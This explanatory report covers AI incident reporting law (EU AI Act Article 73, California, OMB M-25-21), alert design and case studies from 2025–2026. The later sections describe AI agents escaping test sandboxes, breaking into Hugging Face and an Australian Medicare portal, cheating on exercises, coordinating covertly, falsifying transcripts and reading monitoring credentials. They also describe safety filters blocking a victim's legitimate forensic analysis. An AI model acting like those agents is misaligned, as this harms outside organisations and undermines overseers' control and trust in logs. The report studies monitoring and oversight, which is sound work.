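|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | As in California |
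| Must harm have occurred? | Yes | Not in cases of deception | Not in cases of deception |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when | The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

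The EU definition requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses. If a call handler notices a wrong rating and sends an ambulance in time, the software company does not have to report the error under Article 73.

Under California's definition, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody was harmed. This applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An alert from a monitor like the one OpenAI uses for its coding agents could therefore be the first evidence of a reportable incident. Someone would still have to decide whether the model had deceived anyone and how much the risk had grown.

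Under a separate EU rule, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there were and how they had affected the EU.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025 and which Rao and colleagues cite as a source of continuous monitoring requirements. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must monitor such systems for poor performance and adverse effects, with periodic human review, and stop using those that don't meet the minimum practices unless an official grants a waiver. As in Article 26, the organisation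 that uses the system must monitor it, so an agency has to get enough information from its vendor to do so.

### Writing an alert for each duty

Rao and colleagues cite navigating complex policies as one challenge of compliance monitoring, while their example for operational monitoring is the technical problem of logging across distributed infrastructure. In the ambulance program, for instance, counting wrong ratings takes a few lines of code, but a lawyer and a doctor may disagree about which wrong ratings matter.

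| Duty | What an alert can measure | What the alert assumes | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Calls received but not logged, missing entries, age of the oldest record | The separate count of calls is right, and nobody has altered the logs | Which events an investigator would need |
| Maintain accuracy | Share of ratings that match a clinician's verdict | The verdicts are right, and the checked calls are typical | Which errors matter, and how large a drop is acceptable |
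| Avoid unlawful discrimination | Differences in error rates between groups | The service knows who belongs to which group | Whether a difference has a lawful justification |
| Report serious harm | Deaths and hospital admissions soon after a low rating | The records belong to the right caller and arrive in time | Whether the rating contributed to the harm |

The alert for logs is the easiest to write, because software can compare the number of calls in the log with the telephone system's count, say 10,000 a month. But a log of all 10,000 calls can still be almost useless if it stores only the final rating, because an investigator can't tell whether the program misjudged the symptoms or the call handler typed them wrongly. A target of 100% complete entries won't fix this, and may encourage engineers to cut the number of fields so that fewer go missing.

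A retention alert has to cover late deletion as well as early deletion, because data-protection law limits how long the service may keep callers' health details. After a serious incident, a provider must not alter the system in ways that could affect the investigation without first informing the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists changes to log files among the factors to consider when deciding whether a provider has made such an alteration. The company should therefore stop automatic deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, even if the logs are more than six months old.

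Accuracy is harder to turn into an alert. Article 15, in the 2024 text, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy that stays consistent over the system's life, and the provider must declare the level in the instructions. Suppose the company declares 95%, and clinicians check a random 400 of the 10,000 calls each month. Chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. To avoid frequent false alarms, the service sets its threshold at 91.7%, which is three times that distance below 95%. If true accuracy then falls to 93%, which means 200 more wrong ratings a month, the alert will go off in only about one month in six. With verdicts on all 10,000 calls, the threshold could be 94.3% and the service would almost certainly detect the fall in the first month.

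The provider also has some control over the standard. If it had declared 90% for the same program, the fall to 93% would still meet the declared level. The Commission's draft lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions but doesn't say how large a drop is significant. Even a large drop is reportable only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. Overall accuracy also counts a missed heart attack the same as an ambulance sent for a sprained ankle, so a service that tracks only accuracy could improve its figure while more patients die.

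### Steady accuracy, doubled errors for one group

Suppose 1,000 of the monthly calls come from members of an ethnic minority, and the service later learns how urgent each call really was. The company then updates the program.

| Wrong ratings | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Minority callers (1,000 calls) | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Other callers (9,000 calls) | 450 (5%) | 400 (4.4%) |
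| All callers (10,000 calls) | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |

Overall accuracy is 95% in both months because a small improvement for the majority cancelled out a doubling of errors for the minority, so an alert on overall accuracy would not go off.

Comparing the groups helps only if the service compares the right thing. In employment cases, US agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's is evidence of adverse impact. The equivalent here would be the share of calls that the program rates as urgent. Suppose that a fifth of the calls in each group are real emergencies, and that after the update the errors look like this:

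- Among minority callers, the program misses 50 of 200 emergencies and wrongly rates 50 other calls as urgent, so it rates 200 of 1,000 calls as urgent (20%).
- Among other callers, it misses 200 of 1,800 emergencies and wrongly rates 200 other calls as urgent, so it rates 1,800 of 9,000 calls as urgent (20%).

The two rates are identical, so an alert based on the four-fifths rule would not go off. Yet the program misses 25% of minority callers' emergencies and 11% of everyone else's. An alert on missed emergencies would reveal this gap if the service learns of emergencies it sent no ambulance to.

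Group size also matters. The minority's 50 errors usually vary by about seven in either direction by chance, so 100 errors can hardly be chance. If the group made only 100 calls a month, a rise from five errors to ten would be much weaker evidence, because a group of that size will have ten or more errors in about 3% of months even when nothing has changed. A service that checked ten such groups would get at least one such result in about a quarter of months.

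The service also has to know who belongs to the group, and call handlers don't ask about ethnicity in an emergency. It could link calls to health records or use the need for an interpreter as a rough substitute, but the substitute would leave out every minority caller who speaks the majority's language. EU law gives special protection to data about ethnic origin. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Omnibus gives organisations more room to process such data to detect and correct bias. This eases the legal obstacle, but the service would still have to collect the data.

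Even a large and certain difference in error rates does not prove unlawful discrimination. EU equality law prohibits treating people worse because of their ethnic origin. It also prohibits apparently neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The law sets no permitted gap in error rates. A lawyer would want to know why the errors rose, whether the company could have kept the old version for some calls, and how that would have affected other patients. The alert does not provide this information, but without the alert nobody might have looked for it.

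The company may also have to report the difference. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and this part of the definition, unlike the rest, doesn't use the word "serious". The Commission's draft nevertheless limits reports to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, so that authorities don't get reports that need no action. One of its examples, a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds, resembles the ambulance case. But 50 extra errors a month may not count as "large scale". Even if they don't, a court could reject the Commission's limit because it isn't in the Act itself.

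### Linking a death to a rating

The program rates about 8,000 calls a month as not urgent. Suppose software compares these calls with death records and finds that 12 of the callers died within three days. Each match could trigger an alert, but some of these people were probably dying already, and an ambulance would have made no difference.

Under the draft guidance, the program caused a death if the person would not, or probably would not, have died without the malfunction. A doctor therefore has to estimate what would have happened if the ambulance had come in eight minutes instead of 70, because the logs can't show this. The cause can also be indirect, as when a wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors, so the company might argue that the call handler should have overruled the rating. That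 argument is weak if the handler had no time to check the rating or no training in when to doubt it.

The match with death records misses other serious harm. The draft also counts a longer hospital stay and a lasting or temporary impairment of the body as serious. It is much more exact about property, where the damage, repair cost or loss of value should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act as vague about what counts as serious. The draft's medical list is more concrete, but it widens the search, because the ambulance service would need hospital records for every patient who came in later by other means.

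Some deaths fall outside Article 73. If the program is legally a medical device, the AI Act requires the company to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU law on medical devices has its own reporting system. A company that sets up an alert for deaths therefore has to work out which authority would receive a report before it can tell whether one is necessary.

Engineers normally respond to such an alert by correcting the program at once, which can also cause a legal problem. Retraining or reconfiguring the program might destroy evidence of what went wrong, so the company has to inform the authorities before starting an investigation that involves such changes. The ambulance service can still stop using the program in the meantime.

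### Whether an unread alert starts the clock

Suppose the ambulance service's software issues an alert on 1 March about a caller who died after a low rating. Nobody opens it until 9 March, when a reviewer reads it. The reviewer tells the software company the next day, and on 12 March a doctor concludes that the rating probably contributed to the death. The company must report a death immediately once it suspects that the software caused the death, and no later than ten days after the company or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

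| What might count as awareness | Date | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| The software issues the alert | 1 March | 11 March |
| The reviewer reads it | 9 March | 19 March |
| The company hears of it | 10 March | 20 March |
| The doctor reaches a conclusion | 12 March | 22 March |

On the first reading, the company learns of the death one day before its deadline, and the deadline passes before the doctor reaches a conclusion.

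The Act doesn't define awareness. It required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft doesn't define awareness either, and no final version seems to have appeared.

The last date in the table is probably too late to count as the start of awareness. Article 73 requires a report immediately after the company establishes or suspects the causal link, and sets a final deadline that runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. If awareness required an established link, that deadline would start running only when the report was already due, and would have little purpose. So a company can probably be aware of an incident while it is still investigating the cause.

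The first date is also hard to defend. In ordinary language, only people become aware of things. If every alert set a deadline, a service with thousands of mostly false alerts a day would face thousands of deadlines, and the authorities would receive the kind of reports that the Commission wants to filter out. But if the deadline depends on when someone reads the alert, a company can postpone it by leaving alerts unopened, and a company with too few reviewers gets more time than one with enough. A compromise would be to count from when a reasonably diligent organisation would have read the alert. Articles 26 and 72 support this to some extent, because they require deployers and providers to monitor their systems, and an organisation that ignores its alerts for a week is arguably not doing so.

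Other EU rules define awareness differently. Under guidance on medical devices, from which the draft adapts its list of health harms, a manufacturer becomes aware on the day the first employee or representative receives information about a possible serious incident. An alert in an employee's inbox might meet that test before anyone opens it. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on data breaches treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and allow a short investigation first. That would put the date of awareness in the example on or after 9 March.

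The phrase "where applicable, the deployer" is also ambiguous. It may apply only to the ambulance service's own deadline when the service has to report because it can't reach the company. Or it may mean that the company's deadline runs from when the service becomes aware, in which case the company can lose time before it hears anything. The draft is inconsistent. A passage about critical infrastructure counts from when the provider or the deployer becomes aware, while the main list of deadlines mentions only the provider. The draft also says that a deployer that has identified a serious incident should inform the provider within 24 hours. This would limit the lost time to about a day, but only if "identified" and "aware" refer to the same moment.

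Software that closes alerts by itself makes the problem worse. If a triage program had dismissed the alert on 1 March as a coincidence, the service would have received the information, assessed it and acted on it without any person knowing. A regulator might well treat that more seriously than an unread alert, because the organisation chose to let software dismiss alerts.

Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the safest course is to count the reporting deadline from the alert for the few kinds of alert that correspond to a death or another severe harm, and to have someone on duty to read them. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the company doesn't have to wait for the doctor before reporting. It should record separately when the software issued the alert, when someone opened it and when someone decided what it meant, since a regulator may choose any of those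 times as the start.

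## How alerts and reviews worked in incidents of 2025 and 2026

A company can't report an incident on time if it hasn't noticed it, and it may not act even when it has. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, and another month to tell the government. Before a more serious breach the same summer, OpenAI staff examined an alert but let the activity that triggered it continue.

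The table gives the main dates for six incidents. For each, it helps to ask whether there was a signal, whether software turned it into an alert, whether a person reviewed the alert, whether anyone acted, and when outsiders learned of the incident.

| Incident | First known date | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker | OpenAI flags and bans it, June 2025 | Police: after the shooting of 10 February 2026 | About 8 months |
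| Spying campaign that used Claude | Anthropic detects it, mid-September 2025 | Victims and authorities: during the investigation | Up to about 10 days |
| Anthropic's security tests | First breach of an outside organisation, April 2026 | Public: 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI's agent gets in, 18 June 2026 | Australian government: 10 September 2026 | 84 days |
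| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents get in, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face: 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| OpenAI training run | Agent reaches an outside chatbot, 20 September 2026 | Public: by 25 September 2026 | Up to 5 days |

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from the ExploitGym collection and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It did not intend them to have internet access. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI wrote that 198 of the 898 exercises had not been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, exchanged ideas on an improvised message board, and went to Hugging Face for material that might help.

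The technical report describes three warnings before the breach and one after it.

| Date | Warning | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not public |
| 27 June | A security tool issued an alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
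| 5 July | Monitoring software issued an alert after a shared software store had gone down | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | A security tool issued an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The detector raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. Reviewers identified the test responsible and saw that agents were using the software store both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about it would look normal.

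The responders' findings also failed to reach the right people. According to OpenAI, another team saw the message board in May and the responders found it in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it on 5 and 6 July.

Staff responded much more strongly to the 5 July alert, but they treated the problem as a software fault. They closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, reported a vulnerability to the software's developer, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through another weakness. The tests still included unsolvable exercises, which gave the agents a reason to look for one.

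No detector picked up the signs that appeared before May. Agents first wrote a file to the software store on 20 April. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that the model most responsible for the breach had probed its surroundings more and more often as training went on. Nobody was measuring this form of drift at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. A better detector would have helped only with the signs OpenAI missed, so the two kinds need different remedies.

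### Two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted security signals from everyday noise, and several signals together revealed the attack. The company removed the intruder, reported the incident to the police and published its account on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were.

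The attack spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend response was too slow, although the company didn't say so.

Hugging Face then tried to use other companies' commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. These blocks were false positives in the sense used earlier, and they hindered a victim during an emergency. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

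On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool issued an alert that eventually led the company to discover its own involvement. The alert concerned a separate test run, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found login credentials for Hugging Face and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this exchange his favourite detail. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

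OpenAI therefore learned of the breach nine days after it began, partly by luck. If the other agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the company might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the server name.

The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. When agents work this fast, a response within one working day can be too slow to prevent much of the damage.

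### What outsiders could confirm

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions.

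The investigators examined what the agents did and why. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later, so the account of the June alert and the decision to let the test continue comes from OpenAI alone. Its account is believable because it reflects badly on the company, but it omits the reasoning an outsider would most want to examine.

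The two reports also differ on how far the logs can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI wrote that it saw attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Both statements may be true if they refer to different copies of the record, so reviewers need to know which copy they are reading.

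### A new rule for stopping tests

Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored agents' written reasoning in internal coding work, rather than in research tests. The company has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

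Under the new rule, reviewers' uncertainty is a reason to stop a test, whereas in June the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. The 27 June alert was not false, so the rule would probably have halted the test if the software had rated the alert as severe.

The rule will often interrupt harmless work if many of the monitor's alerts are false. Suppose the monitor sends 20 severe alerts a month, 19 of them false, and staff need more than half an hour to rule out ten of those. They would then pause harmless work ten times a month, and managers would soon want a higher threshold. OpenAI is also working on software to stop a test if nobody answers the page, which would remove one cause of delay but make false alarms more disruptive.

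OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. A day's warning is also shorter than the two weeks staff had after the June alert. The plan to define who can pause a test, isolate a system or notify a victim may therefore matter at least as much as the better monitor.

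### The Medicare portal

The search for similar cases after the Hugging Face breach found an earlier one. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent obtained both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

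The agency's own systems did not detect the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI discovered the intrusion only by going back through records of what it called billions of training and evaluation runs. The dates below come mainly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are in Australian time, so the intrusion is dated 19 June instead of 18 June.

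| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has documented the intrusion | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 4 days |
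| Albanese announces it | 24 September | 5 days |

The first delay was a failure to detect the intrusion. Keeping the logs limited the damage, because OpenAI could still find it weeks later. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, a day before the date in the emails.

OpenAI then knew about the intrusion for about a month without telling the affected agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a small site's summary of press coverage and OpenAI's statement, the company wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. That aim is understandable, but the agency couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary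 hearing on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

OpenAI's email about its own agent's intrusion went to an agency address where members of the public can report security weaknesses, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI could have telephoned, and the agency could have used software to put urgent messages first. The email offered a briefing, but even after staff had read it, the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to the Guardian's reporting as relayed by Bot Mutiny.

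A government review later made 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents within fixed deadlines, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* (2026), a Romanian broadcaster's summary of BBC reporting. The government accepted them all, and companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident could have shortened the month of silence, but not the 54 days before it.

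### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. The breaches dated back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes them to mistakes in how the tests were set up.

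Mistakes of this kind are hard for a reviewer to catch. If staff believe an agent can reach only simulated targets, a record of a successful break-in looks like a good test result. A detector that scores the agent's conduct may not help, because the conduct is the same whether the target is real or simulated. A separate check on where network traffic goes could reveal the difference.

### The decision not to call the police

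In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence. People reviewed the case, and the company banned the account. OpenAI considered informing the police but decided that the case didn't meet its standard of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

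In this case, a signal led to an alert, a review and a ban on the account. The dispute is about whether the ban was enough. Those who think OpenAI should have called the police can point out that a ban protects the service but not the people who might be in danger. The police might also have known other things about the user, such as earlier visits or access to weapons, that would have made the conversations more alarming.

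The argument against reporting is that very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. A company that reported every banned account would mostly send the police to people who were never going to hurt anyone, and some of those visits would do harm, especially to people in a mental-health crisis. The shooting alone doesn't show whether the decision was reasonable when staff made it. To judge that, an investigator would need to read the conversations and compare them with similar cases that OpenAI did or did not refer to the police.

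The word "imminent" seems a poor fit for this kind of case, because someone eight months away from an attack may pose a serious danger but not an immediate one. OpenAI's current policy keeps the word but lets reviewers apply it flexibly. More sensitive detectors would not have changed the decision, since the case had already reached people with the authority to make it.

### Two cases in which detection led to action

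In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an investigation of about ten days, during which Anthropic staff banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group had tried to get into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases, so the detection came too late for some victims.

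The evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting its response as a success. The case was also easier to handle than the Medicare one in one important respect, because a company has less reason to delay a report that doesn't admit fault. Anthropic was reporting an outside group that had abused its product, while OpenAI had to tell a government that its own agent had broken in.

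The other case took place at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, when an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The warning was similar to those in May and June, when agents had also exceeded their permitted access, but this time the company stopped the activity.

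Outside pressure probably contributed to the response, along with the new alert rules. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI was under heavy pressure from governments and the press, and the Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. A harder test of the process will be whether staff react the same way after many such alerts, when the pressure has eased.

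### Where each process failed or worked

In a detection failure, no alert comes in time. In a review failure, people examine the evidence but misjudge it. In an authority failure, the people who understand the problem can't stop it or don't reach those who can. In a notification failure, outsiders don't get the information they need to protect themselves.

| Incident | Detection | Review | Authority | Notification |
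|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's part) | Alerts before the breach, but none reported on the breach itself | Failed on 27 June | Findings did not reach the responsible leaders | Same day, once OpenAI saw the link |
| Medicare portal | Failed for up to 54 days | Worked once OpenAI searched old records | No failure reported | Failed for about a month |
| Tumbler Ridge | Worked | Led to a ban | Staff could ban the account | Disputed |
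| GTG-1002 | Worked, but after some intrusions | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| 20 September training run | Worked | Led to a halt | Worked | Within five days |

Anthropic's test breaches are missing from the table because the dates alone don't reveal which stage caused the delay.

Better detectors would have helped most in the Medicare case, where they could have saved nearly eight weeks. Before the Hugging Face breach, improving the detectors would have been harder than adopting a rule that would have made staff stop the test on 27 June, when they already had the necessary information. The Tumbler Ridge case raises the unresolved question of what duties a company has to people outside its service, which better detectors would not settle.

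### Cases that never become public

Each of these six incidents became public because a victim, a journalist or the company disclosed it, and most involved a famous company or serious harm. An alert that led someone to stop an agent within five minutes would rarely make the news, so this sample probably understates how often the process works. It also leaves out every breach that nobody has found. The Medicare intrusion would probably still be undiscovered if the Hugging Face breach hadn't prompted OpenAI to search its old records.

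METR has collected 44 cases in which leading developers' agents acted against users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A rate can't be calculated from these cases without knowing how many agent runs took place and how many of them anyone checked.

More incidents will probably emerge as companies search further back. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Any breaches it finds will add to the number of known incidents, so a company that reviews its old logs can appear to have a worse record than one that doesn't.

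## Who checks the monitoring

Companies usually decide for themselves what to search for and what to publish, so a company that never searches its old logs can look safer than one that does. Companies also choose the metrics, set the thresholds, hire the reviewers and decide how many minutes they can spend on each alert. The resulting figures can mislead even if everyone is honest. If a hurried reviewer closes a real violation as harmless, the company will record it as a false alarm, and an engineer may then raise the threshold to prevent similar alerts.

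### How a target can hide a worse result

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named Goodhart's law as a major difficulty in monitoring. Under this law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, the number of alerts may stop being a fair sign of trouble once a manager's bonus depends on it.

The chatbot from the earlier examples has 100 violations a day. With a second detector, its monitoring produces 281 alerts a day, of which 81 are real, and three reviewers can read them all. If a manager asks for half as many alerts, the team can raise the threshold. If the manager instead wants two reviewers to close every alert within 24 hours, the team can have software close any that nobody has opened by then. The table assumes that the higher threshold leaves 60 real alerts and 80 false ones, and that reviewers make no mistakes.

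| | Before | Higher threshold | Unread alerts closed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 281 | 140 | 281 |
| Closed within 24 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reviewers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Violations confirmed | 81 | 60 | 55 |
| Violations missed or closed unread | 19 | 40 | 45 |

The higher threshold doubles the number of violations that nobody deals with. The company can't get that number from its alert log, so its report is unlikely to include it. The company can still report half as many alerts, a rise in precision from 29% to 43%, lower costs and a 26% fall in confirmed violations, all of which sound like progress.

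Raising an alert threshold can be legitimate, since a shorter queue can help overworked reviewers find more violations. An outsider therefore needs to know why the company changed the threshold and how many violations it expected to miss as a result.

A company can make cheating harder by pairing each target with a second measure that would get worse if people cheated. For example, it could report the number of alerts alongside the share of planted violations that a reviewer confirmed. This works only if the people who have to meet the target can't recognise the planted cases.

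Some workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Others said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. One asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The problems raised at the workshop are plausible, but the remarks don't establish how common they are.

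### What eleven AI developers publish

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues published a survey of the monitoring policies of eleven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They read each company's public safety and security documents and coded each practice as explicit, vague or not mentioned. This table counts their codes for seven of the practices.

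| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for finding flaws (bug bounties) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Deliberate attacks to test the system (red teaming) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing by staff | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing what happens to outputs downstream | 2 | 0 | 9 |

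About half of the companies described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Cohere and OpenAI both mentioned an incident response plan but gave no operational details. None of the survey's summaries of the eleven policies includes a detector's error rate, an alert threshold or the number of reviewers, so a reader cannot tell from them what share of violations a company's monitoring catches.

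The survey measures what companies publish in these documents, which can differ from what they do. It found no mention of user monitoring at Anthropic, yet Anthropic detected and banned the group that was using Claude Code for spying. The survey can also overstate what a company does, since the company may describe a process that its staff rarely follow. Some of the ratings are generous too. Magic is rated as having an explicit bug bounty, although the survey's summary mentions only a web form for reporting suspected vulnerabilities.

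### Guidelines that an outsider could test

Sidhu and colleagues propose guidelines to make monitoring more consistent, and present them as a starting point. Several of the guidelines cover choices that companies now make in private.

| Guideline | What an outsider would need to check it | How a company could comply and still monitor badly |
|---|---|---|
| Document tolerances for false positives and false negatives | The tolerances, and a sample of unflagged cases | Choose a very generous tolerance |
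| Recalibrate thresholds on a schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes | A dated record of changes, with reasons and test results | Raise the threshold every time |
| Keep the rules that suppress alerts open to audit, and never suppress severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly | The rules, and a sample of suppressed alerts | Rate fewer alerts as severe |
| Store logs so that tampering is detectable | A way to verify the logs that the company can't alter | Fail to record the event at all |

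The guideline on tolerances is the most useful because it requires a company to state in advance how many violations it is prepared to miss. An outsider could compare that figure with the results. The guideline also requires companies to record the number of false negatives, but they can only estimate it from unflagged traffic, and an outsider would need access to the same traffic to check the estimate. The guidelines don't set a maximum tolerance, so a company could document a 60% miss rate and still comply.

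Recalibration is easier to verify because each change leaves a dated record. The record shows that someone adjusted the threshold, but to check whether the adjustment was an improvement, an outsider would have to run the old and new thresholds on the same labelled cases.

A tamper-evident log usually gives each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The company could still rebuild the chain undetected unless someone outside holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. This protection would have been relevant at OpenAI, where agents falsified parts of some transcripts, but it can't correct an entry that was false when the software first wrote it.

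The guidelines also recommend targets for the mean time to detection, which can discourage a company from looking for old incidents. Suppose a company has ten break-ins and detects nine of them within an hour. If it never finds the tenth, its mean is at most an hour. If it searches its logs and finds the tenth after 90 days, its mean rises to about nine days. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that missing such a target could lead to an external audit, so the company might face an audit because it searched its logs.

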